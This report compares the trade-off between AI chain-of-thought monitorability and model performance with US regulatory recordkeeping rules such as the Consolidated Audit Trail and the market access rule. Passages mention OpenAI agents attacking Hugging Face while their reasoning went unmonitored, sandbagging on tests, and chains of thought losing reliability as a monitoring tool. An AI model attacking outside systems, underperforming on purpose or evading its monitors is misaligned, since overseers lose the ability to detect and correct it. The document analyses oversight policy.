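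Achiam and Shavit agree that the technique will not last forever. Achiam's best point is that a company whose safety case relies on readable reasoning may keep trusting it after it has stopped working. OpenAI is at risk of this because its primary bet, according to its chief scientist, is getting steadily less reliable. This is a strong argument for investing in alternatives now, but not for dropping readable reasoning before those alternatives work.

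Carroll expects monitorability to limit how fast responsible developers can proceed. A small remaining tendency to misbehave does more damage in a more capable model, so a developer needs better monitoring to keep the risk constant. Pachocki likewise expects confidence in monitoring to hold back general AI progress. If they are right, the private loss in the game will grow as models improve, and firms will have more reason to protect readable reasoning. But a developer willing to release a model it can't monitor faces no such limit until something goes wrong.

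The part of this dispute that evidence could most easily settle is the claim that a better way to monitor models will soon be available. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted in September 2026 that within a year, monitors that read a model's internal numbers would match or beat chain-of-thought monitors. Greenblatt doubted it, and warned that the new monitors might do better only because chains of thought had lost their value. A fair test would therefore compare the new monitors with what chain-of-thought monitors achieved on older models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. It would also include kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had trained the new monitors to find.

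Researchers could also learn how much of the decline developers can prevent. draganover asks all leading developers to publish their models' perplexity alongside their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done. If models with the same perplexity have similar horizons whichever company built them, developers can do little about that part of the problem through restraint in architecture and later training. If the horizons differ widely, developers have more control than OpenAI's explanation of Astra suggests.

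Carroll's prediction will be harder to check, because companies delay models for many reasons. OpenAI's pause supports it only partly, since the pause was for safety and security in general. The evidence would be much stronger if a developer held back a finished model and published the monitorability score that led to the decision.

No experiment can determine how much performance is worth giving up to keep readable reasoning, a tool that may work for only another year or two. A developer and the public could accept the same forecast and still choose differently, because lower performance would hurt the developer, while the public would bear much of the damage from an unforeseen failure.

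## The Consolidated Audit Trail in US securities markets

Stock markets faced a conflict between speed and auditability long before AI developers did. By 2010 computers handled most trading in American shares. They spread orders across many exchanges and changed or cancelled them within milliseconds, while exchanges and brokers kept separate records in different formats. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Staff at the two federal agencies that regulate shares and futures had to reconstruct the crash from incompatible logs. They published their findings on 30 September, almost five months later.

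The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US markets in shares and share options, ordered the industry to build a better record, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). This database follows orders in those markets from when a broker receives them until they trade or are cancelled. The industry did not finish it until 2024. It cost far more than the SEC had expected and led to lawsuits over money and privacy, but there is little sign that it slowed trading.

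### Why the old records fell short

Regulators already collected a lot of data before the crash. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the older systems. For decades brokers reported their trades on paper forms called blue sheets, which regulators replaced with an electronic version in the late 1980s. Blue sheets cover only completed trades, so they leave out changed or cancelled orders, which can be the most important evidence. For example, a trader can push up a price by placing large buy orders and cancelling them before they execute.

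Other audit trails did include orders, but each covered only part of the market. The SEC obtained one for Nasdaq shares in 1996 and another for options in 2000, both by settling enforcement cases. The Nasdaq system, known as OATS, later grew to cover all shares listed on exchanges. Even then, the SEC found that combining it with other sources was slow, complicated and prone to error.

Two logs are easy to combine only if they share an identifier. Suppose a broker logs an order as number 7841, and the exchange that receives it logs it as B-19. If neither log contains the other's number, an investigator has to match the entries by stock, size and time. That may work for an unusual order, but not when hundreds of orders for 100 shares of the same stock arrive in the same second.

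The SEC proposed a single audit trail on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash. It had probably been working on the idea already, but the crash made the proposal much easier to defend.

### One order and its records

In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to design the database together. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private non-profit that supervises brokers under the SEC's oversight. The exchanges also have a legal duty to police their members. The SEC approved the joint plan in November 2016.

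Under the plan, exchanges, FINRA and brokers report when they receive an order, send it elsewhere, change it, cancel it or execute it. They must record times to the millisecond, or more finely if their systems already do. For events handled manually, the nearest second is enough.

Suppose a customer uses a broker's app to order 500 shares. The broker sends the order to an exchange, where 300 shares trade immediately. Two minutes later the customer cancels the rest.

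| Time | Event | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | The broker receives the order | Broker |
| 10:00:00.012 | The broker sends it to the exchange | Broker |
| 10:00:00.013 | The exchange receives it | Exchange |
| 10:00:00.014 | 300 shares trade | Exchange |
| 10:02:10.400 | The customer cancels the other 200 | Broker and exchange |

Each record shares an identifier with the one before it. The database's operator uses these identifiers to link the records into a chain and gives the chain a single number. An investigator can then start with the trade and work back to the broker and the original order. The seller's order has its own chain.

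The database identifies each customer only by a code. The broker first turns the customer's Social Security number into an interim value, and a separate, secure system turns that value into the final code. The same person should get the same code at every broker, so regulators can follow one customer's trading across the market without knowing the customer's identity.

The timestamps are inexact because no two clocks agree perfectly. The plan allows brokers' clocks to be up to 50 milliseconds off the national time standard, and clocks used only for manual events to be up to one second off. Exchanges' clocks must be accurate to within 100 microseconds. If the broker's clock in the example ran 30 milliseconds fast, the records would show the exchange receiving the order 29 milliseconds before the broker sent it.

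The chain resolves that contradiction, since an order can't arrive before someone sends it. But no chain connects two customers who use different brokers. One broker's clock could be 50 milliseconds fast and the other's 50 milliseconds slow, so if their records are less than 100 milliseconds apart, nobody can tell from the broker records alone which order came first. The fastest trading firms react in microseconds, so even the new records are too coarse to show who reacted to whom in some cases.

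The CAT also leaves out futures, which a different agency regulates. The official report on the flash crash found that a large sale of stock-index futures helped trigger it, so regulators would still need other data to reconstruct a similar event.

### Reporting after the trade

The reporting deadlines answer the question of whether the CAT delays orders. According to the SEC, they run as follows:

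- By 8 a.m. on the day after the trade, firms must report the day's events.
- By noon that day, the operator must tell them about errors.
- By 8 a.m. on the second day, regulators must have access to the raw data.
- By 8 a.m. on the third day, firms must send corrections.
- By 8 a.m. on the sixth day, regulators must have the corrected and linked records.

The broker in the example has 22 hours to report an order that took 14 milliseconds to trade. The brokers' reporting day ends at 4:15 p.m., so they have almost 16 hours to report even the last order of the day. Reporting doesn't have to delay any order. Firms must record the time of each event as it happens, but this takes very little computing. Brokers already had to keep records of their orders, and they can copy those records to another computer and send them overnight. The checks that brokers must run before sending an order, by contrast,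 do delay it.

The legal fights support this conclusion. Citadel Securities, a trading firm whose business depends on speed, joined the American Securities Association, which represents financial firms, in challenging the CAT's funding. According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Brasher, 2025), they argued that the CAT was unlawful, that the SEC had divided its costs unfairly, and that the SEC had relied on an outdated economic analysis. None of these arguments was about slower trading, although Citadel would have had good reason to object if the CAT had delayed each order by even a few microseconds.

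Market activity also grew while the CAT was coming into use. The SEC calculates that the median number of options quotes per day rose nearly 28-fold, from about 8.8 billion in January 2017 to about 243.8 billion in March 2025. Quotes might have grown even faster without the CAT, but this much growth would be unlikely if the CAT seriously impeded fast trading.

### How the cost grew

The exchanges first hired Thesys Technologies, a trading-technology company, to build the database. They were supposed to start reporting to it in November 2017 but started a year late. In early 2019 they replaced Thesys with FINRA, which set up a subsidiary called FINRA CAT to run the database. FINRA is also one of the database's owners and one of its main users.

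In September 2019 the SEC proposed that the exchanges and FINRA publish a full plan for completing the CAT and report on their progress every quarter (SEC, 2019). In April 2020 it let brokers begin reporting in five phases. The database started operating that year, and in July 2024 the exchanges and FINRA told the SEC that the CAT was complete, twelve years after Rule 613 and fourteen after the crash.

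Court and SEC documents show how far the project exceeded the estimates the SEC made in 2016.

| | Estimate in 2016 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of building | $37.5 million to $65 million | $518 million by the end of 2022 |
| Yearly cost of running | About $55.8 million | $248 million in the first budget for 2025, $156 million in the budget for 2026 |
| Records per year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |
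| Records per day | 58 billion | About 611 billion in 2024 |

The daily figure for 2024 is based on 252 trading days, as the SEC's estimate was. The running costs include only the central database. Brokers and exchanges also spend money preparing and correcting their reports, and in April 2026 the SEC was still asking them how much.

Higher volume explains much of the overrun. The 2016 estimates work out to about $3.80 per million records. In 2023 the CAT took in 116 trillion records and cost nearly $200 million to run, or about $1.70 per million. Each record cost less than half what the SEC had expected, but there were eight times as many. The price of computing fell over those years, so the lower unit cost doesn't prove that the operator ran the system well.

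Later cuts suggest that the CAT could have cost less to run from the start. The budget fell from $248 million to $156 million in little more than a year, after the SEC relaxed some requirements and the operator made other savings. The operator no longer has to link records as quickly or reprocess as many late ones, and it can move older data to cheaper storage. The CAT brings the logs together in one place but hasn't fully solved the old problem of their incompatibility. The operator still has to convert reports from a range of formats, which uses computing power and makes the data harder to interpret.

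Some savings came from storing less data. In March 2026 the SEC allowed the exchanges and FINRA to delete all data more than three years old, and to delete quotes from options market makers, the firms that constantly offer to buy and sell, after six months. An investigator who learns of a fraud four years late may find that the records are gone. This is a reasonable way to save money if regulators rarely use old data, but it shows that pressure to cut costs can weaken an audit trail years after the industry agreed to build it.

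### Who pays

Under the 2016 plan, exchanges and brokers were to share the cost of the CAT, but the plan did not specify how. For years the exchanges and FINRA covered it through loans to the company that owns the database. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that splits the CAT cost assigned to each trade equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange or FINRA.

That formula also let the exchanges and FINRA pass their share on to brokers. If only FINRA did so, brokers would pay 77% of the total. If every exchange did too, brokers would pay all of it, and could in turn charge their customers. But brokers have no vote on how the CAT operates. They can only advise the committee that sets its budget, where FINRA and each exchange have one vote apiece. According to a letter from FINRA's lawyers that the SEC quotes, four groups of exchanges, each under common ownership,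 hold 21 of the 27 votes.

On 25 July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit struck down the formula. Brasher writes that the SEC had always said exchanges and brokers would both pay, and gave no good reason for allowing brokers to bear the whole cost. The SEC had also failed to consider that the exchanges would have "little incentive to keep CAT costs down" if they could pass those costs on. It had relied on its 2016 economic analysis, although the real costs were several times higher. The court did not decide whether the CAT itself was lawful.

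The exchanges controlled the audit trail's budget but could make others pay for it, so they had little reason to economise. An AI developer has almost the opposite incentive, to spend too little on monitoring that also benefits others. In both cases, whoever decides how much to spend does not face all the consequences.

After the ruling, the exchanges and FINRA ran the CAT on money they had already collected. In March 2026 the SEC approved a new version of the formula. It keeps the three-way split but has no new fee that passes an exchange's share directly to brokers. The SEC acknowledged that exchanges could still recover the money indirectly through their other fees. Brokers' payments under this version end after 31 March 2028, because the SEC did not want to set a permanent arrangement while it was reviewing the whole system. FINRA (2026) filed to charge brokers for May to December 2026.

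Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association sued again within days of the SEC's decision. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), the main trade body for brokers, asked to file a brief supporting them (*Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae*, 2026).

### Customers' personal data

The original plan would have put individual investors' Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers into one database. Brokers, civil-liberties groups and some of the SEC's own commissioners objected that it would attract hackers and let the government watch people it did not suspect of anything. Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

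The SEC conceded in stages. In March 2020 it let the exchanges and FINRA stop collecting those three items. In February 2025 it let them stop collecting the names, addresses and birth years of American investors. In January 2026 it made both changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and allowed the deletion of personal data already in the system.

Regulators can still follow a customer's trading through the code. To get a name, they have to ask the broker, often through the electronic blue sheets that the CAT was partly meant to replace. The codes also work less well for foreign customers, who may end up with several if they show different identity documents to different brokers. Protecting customers' privacy has therefore made investigations slower and less complete.

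The exchanges and FINRA also considered abolishing the codes to save money, and asked for comments on this in December 2025. Some of the brokers who had complained about the CAT's cost warned that regulators would then send more requests for information, which would also be expensive to answer. The New York Stock Exchange had already told the SEC that its exchanges needed the codes to carry out their regulatory duties.

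Removing names did not end the argument. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, wanted the 2026 review to consider people's right to take part in the market "unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing" (quoted in Lofchie, *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection*). SIFMA argues in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that the order data is sensitive even without names, and that regulators can download large parts of it into their own systems, which gives hackers more places to attack. It wants the SEC to return to its August 2020 proposal for tighter security (SEC, 2020) and make regulators analyse the data inside a secure workspace.

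### What regulators do with it

The CAT's clearest advantage is that it includes orders that never traded. The SEC says regulators use this information to investigate spoofing, in which a trader places orders without intending to let them trade, and layering, which is spoofing with several orders at different prices. Blue sheets can't reveal either practice because they list only completed trades. SEC staff also used the CAT to study the frenzied trading in GameStop shares in early 2021.

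The CAT has also replaced some older systems, including OATS, which FINRA shut down in September 2021. It is now the only source that lets regulators follow individual orders across the whole market. Abolishing it without a successor would leave them with less information than they had in 2010.

None of this shows that the benefits justify the cost. Useful evidence would include the number of spoofing cases that regulators could not have brought without the CAT, and how long investigations took before and after it was introduced. Some of the benefit may also be deterrence, which is hard to measure because the deterred offences never happen. In April 2026, the SEC asked the public whether the CAT was necessary and whether to replace it.

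Critics disagree about the remedy. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal group, says that Congress never authorised the CAT and that its fees amount to a tax on investors, according to National Law Review's *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order* (2025). A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all. Many trading firms want a smaller version. They complain, for example, that a broker and an exchange must both report an order that passes between them. The second report costs money, but it also lets regulators check the two reports against each other, so the SEC has asked whether removing it would make the data less accurate.

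The firms' case for simplifying the CAT is stronger than the case for abolishing it. The recent savings suggest that it did not need everything in the original design, but the spoofing investigations show that at least some of the order data is useful in ways that older records are not.

### The SEC's plan to take over

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to run the CAT itself. The proposal would replace Rule 613 with a new Rule 17a-26, under which exchanges and brokers would report largely the same information directly to the SEC or to an organisation it chooses. Congress would pay for the database through the SEC's budget. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said in 2025 that the CAT's costs had "ballooned beyond belief". According to Randall, Atkins now wants it to be "accountable in its governance and disciplined in its costs".

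The proposal would also add clock accuracy requirements to the SEC's own rules. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the proposal sets the familiar limits of 50 milliseconds for most clocks and one second for those used only for manual orders and for reports on how firms divide trades among accounts. Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and during the day, and keep logs of the checks for at least three years.

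Much of the industry supports funding the CAT through Congress. SIFMA, FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq and two other exchange companies had told the SEC they supported this before the proposal came out, and SIFMA then welcomed the proposal itself (*SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail*, Traders Magazine, 2026). Several of these organisations had been on opposite sides of the funding dispute.

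Investors would probably still pay for the CAT after the change, because the law requires the SEC to recover its budget through fees on exchanges and FINRA, which in practice charge their members, who charge their customers. The main difference is that one agency would answer to Congress for the cost, and would have a reason to ask whether each feature is worth the money. Congress could also cut the budget so much that the CAT no longer worked well.

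The SEC is accepting comments until 25 January 2027 and has not said when it will make a final decision. Until it decides, Rule 613 stays in force, firms keep reporting daily, and FINRA CAT keeps running the database.

### Actions without reasons

The CAT records what traders did but not why. Whether a cancelled order was spoofing depends on the trader's intent, because cancelling an order after the market moves is not wrong in itself. An honest trader and a spoofer can leave identical records of a single order. Investigators can look for patterns, such as a trader who repeatedly places large buy orders, sells at the higher price and then cancels the buy orders. But for direct evidence of intent, they need messages, testimony or the instructions in a trading program.

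The closest equivalent to the Consolidated Audit Trail in AI is a log of an agent's tool use. An agent's chain of thought is more like a trader's private notes, which is why investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed it to establish the agents' motives. A log of actions would also do little to expose sandbagging, where an agent deliberately fails a test.

The CAT was also comparatively easy to require because electronic trading produces the data anyway. A broker can't send an order to an exchange without creating a message, and the SEC required a copy. Similarly, an AI developer could store the reasoning its models already write, and give investigators access to it later, without slowing down much. As with the CAT, the developer would have to pay for storage and security and protect people's privacy, since a chain of thought may repeat a customer's medical history or business plans.

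Requiring the Consolidated Audit Trail is different from requiring an AI developer to keep producing written reasoning that it would otherwise shorten or replace with latent steps. The developer's customers would have to wait while the model wrote the reasoning.

The CAT's designers faced a small version of this problem on trading floors, where some brokers still call out orders and prices. Speech does not create an electronic record, so someone would have to make one. Some firms told the SEC that every floor participant would need to hire a full-time employee just to do this. The SEC thought there were cheaper ways, because floor traders already enter much of the information into electronic devices they carry. It refused to exempt spoken orders and quotes permanently, but postponed the requirement to report them until 31 July 2030.

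## Other rules that traded speed for checks and records

The Consolidated Audit Trail did not slow trading, because brokers report their orders hours after they send them. A rule the SEC adopted in November 2010 did slow trading, because it made brokers check every order before it reached an exchange. Three other US rules made banks save staff messages, truckers log their hours electronically, and lenders explain why they refused credit, even though skipping these steps would have been quicker.

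### Checks before every order

By 2010 many brokers let fast-trading customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier. Under an arrangement called naked access, the broker did not check these orders before they reached the exchange. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) cites an estimate that naked access made up 38% of daily trading in US shares. It also gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, which would place $720 million of orders in two minutes.

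Traders wanted naked access because checks take time, and some firms had removed their own limits for the same reason. The futures broker MF Global had removed limits before a rogue trader lost it $141.5 million in February 2008, according to the Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010). One of the five brokerage firms interviewed for Clark and Ranjan's *How Do Broker-Dealers/Futures Commission Merchants Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (2012) was a cautious broker that had lost customers to rivals with fewer checks or none. The SEC feared that competition would push other cautious brokers into offering naked access.

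The new market access rule banned it, and most of the rule's requirements took effect in July 2011. A broker must block orders that would exceed a preset credit limit, that appear to have the wrong price or size, or that look like duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself rather than leave them to the customer. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule.

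The SEC expected the checks to cost 1,375 brokers about $114 million to set up and $113 million a year to run. Each figure works out to a little over $80,000 per broker. Some commenters thought the technology alone would cost a firm $1 million or more a year. The SEC replied that most brokers already had most of what they needed. It accepted that orders would take longer and that some small firms' trading strategies might stop working.

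Lee's *Land of Sponsored Access* gives industry averages from around 2009 for the delay. A typical set of checks took about 125 microseconds (millionths of a second). Orders from a customer whose computers sat next to the exchange's took 550 to 750 microseconds with checks and 250 to 350 without. The checks themselves explain less than half of that gap, and the rest presumably came from routing orders through the broker's equipment. Only a firm racing others to the same trade would notice such a delay, but it could decide whether that firm won.

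Brokers and their suppliers then competed to make the checks faster. The trade publication A-Team Insight reported that Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and Nomura claimed to have cut the delay to two or three microseconds. Fixnetix put the checks on a specialised chip and said it could run more than 20 of them in under 100 nanoseconds (0.1 microseconds). A rival chip took less than 60 nanoseconds, according to WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed Launches CME-Certified Ultra-Fast FPGA*. These are sellers' figures, but even if the true delay were ten times what Fixnetix claimed, it would be less than 1% of the old average.

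The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) found that most of the firms it interviewed that built their own systems ran fewer checks on some strategies to save time. These firms evidently disagreed with Fixnetix's chief technology officer, who said the industry had always had to choose between speed and risk, but that choices were now "a thing of the past" (Flanagan, *Hardware Speeds Pre-Trade Risk*, 2012).

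The rule still made the market work better for most people who used it. Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, found that the checks slowed orders and drove some speed-dependent strategies out of the market. This gave firms that post prices more time to update them when news arrived, so they lost less to faster traders trading on outdated prices. Because these firms compete, they passed the whole benefit on to the people who trade with them through lower trading costs.

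### Knight Capital's missing check

The rule had been in force for just over a year when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million on trades it made by mistake in 45 minutes. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight installed new software in late July 2012 on seven of the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders carried a marker that switched on the old code.

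The old code was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the shares, and it never retested the old code. On 1 August the server kept sending orders without limit, turning 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight checked orders mostly before they reached these servers. It had no adequate check on the orders the servers sent out, such as comparing them with the orders that had come in. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop any orders. A person had to watch Knight's main risk monitor and know the limits, and the monitor fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but they were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

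Speed is a poor excuse for these gaps. A cap on orders per second would have added very little delay, and the Chicago Fed lists it among the controls that might have contained the loss. Knight had the information it needed to stop the disaster but had not connected it to any control that could halt trading. OpenAI made a similar mistake with the Hugging Face attack. Its agents discussed the attack openly in their reasoning, but no monitor read that reasoning in time.

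The SEC fined Knight $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). That is less than 3% of what the mistake had already cost the firm. Bashur and Eckert (2021) calculate in *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity* that fines for all violations of the rule came to about $80 million in its first ten years. They complain that firms have had to piece together what the rule requires from enforcement cases. The SEC (2026) has since included the rule in a package of proposed amendments.

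### Bankers' unrecorded messages

Brokers, including those owned by the big banks, must keep the business messages they send and receive. *The Off-Channel Communications Sweep May Be Going Offline* (Briz and Kernisky, 2025) explains that firms must also store them where they are easy to retrieve. A company email system can do this automatically, so keeping the record takes employees no time. But many employees found it more convenient to use WhatsApp, Signal or iMessage on their own phones, which left the firm without a copy.

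The firms' own policies had generally banned unrecorded messages, according to Compliance Chief 360's *SEC, CFTC Order Firms to Pay $555M in Penalties for Recordkeeping Failures*. The bans did not work well, partly because the people who were supposed to enforce them also broke them. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Continues Focus on Off-Channel Communications* (2024) notes that senior managers exchanged such messages with junior employees they supervised.

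The large fines began in December 2021, when JPMorgan paid $125 million. In September 2022 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) fined a group of financial firms about $1.8 billion. Several paid $200 million each, according to Carlton Fields' *SEC and CFTC Fines for Texting Augur Billions More from DOJ*. By January 2025 the two agencies had charged more than 100 firms and imposed over $3 billion in penalties, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

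Firms responded by giving staff company phones, buying surveillance software and running more training. Alston & Bird (2024) describes a round of 26 fines in which three firms that had taken steps like these and then reported themselves received much smaller penalties, in some cases a tenth of what comparable firms paid. These figures don't show how many conversations moved back to recorded channels, and a regulator would find it very hard to count the ones that didn't.

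The SEC then changed its mind about whether these cases were worth bringing. After a last round of fines in January 2025, it brought no more cases in the first half of that year. In April 2026 it published a review of its enforcement work, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). According to the review, the SEC's previous leadership had brought 95 actions and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties for unrecorded messages without identifying any direct harm to investors. Patterson Belknap's *SEC Enforcement Results for FY 2025* quotes the SEC calling this and other work "a misallocation of Commission resources".

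Firms still have to keep their messages. Hoyle (2026) writes in *FINRA Is Still Following Off-Channel Enforcement Even If the SEC Isn’t Leading* that FINRA continues to penalise those that don't. Hoyle has an interest in making this claim, as an employee of a company that sells message-archiving software.

The SEC may be right that its staff could have spent their time better on fraud. But the lack of identified harm is weak evidence that the messages the firms failed to keep were harmless, since those messages might have shown the harm. Any recordkeeping rule is open to the SEC's criticism, because its costs are visible every year, while its benefits appear only when an investigator needs a particular record and finds it.

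### Truckers' electronic logs

US law limits how long truck drivers can work and drive, to prevent crashes caused by fatigue. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) cites an estimate that up to 20% of crashes involving buses and large trucks involve a tired driver. For decades drivers recorded their hours in paper logs that were easy to falsify. From 18 December 2017, most large trucks had to carry an electronic logging device. The device monitors the engine and records when it is running, whether the truck is moving and how far the truck has gone, as *Electronic Logging Device Compliance of Small and Medium Size Motor Carriers* explains.

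The Department of Transportation had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. Supply chain researchers Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested this with federal data and found that drivers obeyed the limits on hours much more often. They write in EHS Today's *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019) that the most serious violations fell by about 36% soon after the deadline and by more than 50% once the government enforced the rule strictly.

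But the number of crashes did not fall. It rose by 9% among carriers with two to 20 trucks, the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reports. Balthrop told the magazine that unsafe driving, which includes speeding and following too closely, rose by about a third among carriers that adopted the devices because of the rule.

Drivers had a reason to speed because the rule's main drawback was lost driving time, and many drivers earn more when they cover more miles. A driver who took 12 hours for a 660-mile trip, and hid the extra hour in a paper log, averaged 55 miles an hour. To finish the same trip in 11 hours, the driver has to average 60. Scott likewise said in FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects* that drivers had to work faster because the rule had made them less productive.

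This was not a randomised experiment, and something else might have made the roads more dangerous in 2018. However, unsafe driving rose most among small and medium-sized carriers that had not used the devices before, as we would expect if the rule was responsible. Some critics said the researchers should have counted only crashes caused by fatigue. Balthrop replied that fatigue was only one factor, because the rule had also changed drivers' incentives. That is a good answer if the aim is safer roads, because the devices could have prevented some fatigue crashes while speeding caused at least as many others.

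### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require US lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit. A traditional scorecard awards a fixed number of points for each fact about the applicant, so the lender can simply report where the applicant lost the most points. A complex model may predict defaults better, but the effect of one fact can depend on all the others, so the lender has no fixed points to compare.

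The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the law, said in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) that lenders must comply even when their algorithms prevent them from identifying their reasons for refusing credit. They must give the "specific, principal reasons" for the refusal, and not understanding their own model is no excuse, as Visbanking's *CFPB* reports. The law therefore does not ban any type of model, but a lender can't use one for these decisions unless it can find out why it refused someone.

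Lenders could comply by continuing to use a scorecard, by restricting a complex model (for example, so that a higher income never lowers the score), or by using any model and calculating the reasons afterwards.

A common way to calculate them uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose a model gives a typical approved applicant a score of 700, and the lender refuses anyone below 650. Maria, who has larger debts and a shorter credit history, scores 620. The lender can start with the typical applicant and swap in Maria's details to see how each one changes the score.

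| Details used | Score |
|---|---|
| Typical approved applicant | 700 |
| Maria's debts only | 680 |
| Maria's credit history only | 690 |
| Both | 620 |

Maria's debts lower her score by 20 points if the lender swaps them in first and by 70 if it swaps them in second, which averages 45. Her credit history lowers it by 10 or 60 points, which averages 35. The two averages add up to the full 80 points, and the lender would give debts as the main reason.

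This calculation uses the model itself, so the lender isn't just inventing a plausible explanation. But the result depends on whom the lender compares Maria with. If the lender had started with a typical applicant instead of a typical approved one, and that person had the same debts as Maria, her debts would have contributed nothing to the result. The two averages also don't show that fixing either problem alone would have got her the loan.

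The CFPB later warned lenders against another shortcut, ticking the nearest reason on the checklist of common reasons in its sample forms. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) states that lenders can't do this when the listed reasons do not accurately describe why they refused someone. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) criticised the agency's "overt suspicion" of AI and machine learning.

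The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025. The circular had only interpreted the law, so withdrawing it did not remove the duty to give reasons. In April 2026 the agency finished a revision of Regulation B, which took effect on 21 July. The revision ended the test that could make a lender liable for unequal effects on different groups even without intent to discriminate. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons.

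The duty's effect on lending is hard to measure. Its main drawback is any accuracy lenders lose by avoiding models they can't explain, and lenders rarely publish the models they decided not to use.

### Four questions about the five rules

Whether such a rule works depends largely on how closely the record is tied to the work, whether competitors bear the same burden, whether regulators can catch cheating, and whether technology makes compliance cheaper.

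| Rule | By-product or part of the work? | Did all competitors pay at once? | Could a regulator detect evasion? | Did the cost fall over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated Audit Trail | By-product | Nearly, though brokers joined in phases | Often, by comparing brokers' and exchanges' reports | Per record, but the total rose |
| Market access checks | Part of the work | Yes, all brokers | Sometimes only after a failure | Yes, the delay almost vanished |
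| Staff messages | By-product, if staff used company systems | Yes on paper, but evaders avoided the inconvenience | With difficulty | No clear evidence |
| Electronic truck logs | By-product of running the engine | No, some carriers already had the devices | Yes for hours, but drivers could speed instead | The lost driving time remained |
| Reasons for refusing credit | Part of the work with a scorecard, extra work with a complex model | Yes, all lenders | Only by testing the model | Probably, as software for calculating reasons improved |

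Storing reasoning that a model has already written is like reporting to the Consolidated Audit Trail. Making the model write it is more like a market access check, because the customer has to wait. But the second comparison fails when the model needs the text to solve the problem, since a broker can remove a check and still send the same order, while a model that stops writing may get the answer wrong. That need protects readable reasoning on hard tasks for as long as models can't do them any other way.

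The protection disappears once a model can do the work without writing. A developer could still make the model write out its steps, but the text might then be closer to a lender's after-the-fact reasons than to a record of how the model reached its answer. It could also be less reliable than those reasons, because a lender can calculate Shapley values from its model's actual behaviour, while a chain of thought is the language model's own account and may leave out what mattered. Shapley values would be hard to use instead, because a language model may respond to thousands of words with a long series of actions, and a ranking of the most influential words would not explain a plan.

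A rule's effect on competition depends on whether it burdens all competitors at once. After the SEC announced the ban on naked access, one of the brokers that Clark and Ranjan interviewed gained customers who had previously had such access through other brokers. Since every broker now had to run checks, customers chose between them on other grounds. A rule that made all five developers in the game keep readable reasoning would have a similar effect, and each would end up 14 better off than if all of them had dropped it.

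A similar rule would be harder to apply to AI developers. Anyone trading on a US exchange has to use an SEC-regulated broker, but people can use AI without going through a regulated intermediary. They can use a foreign company's model over the internet or download an open-weight model. The Chicago Fed warned of a similar problem in 2010, that trading limits in one country might drive firms to another. A developer can also run a model internally without selling it to anyone, as OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

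If a rule is vague, firms can still compete by doing less to comply with it. Some brokers interviewed worried that if regulators did not specify which checks to run, customers would move to the brokers that ran the fewest. "Readable reasoning" is much vaguer than a credit limit, so developers could compete by interpreting it loosely.

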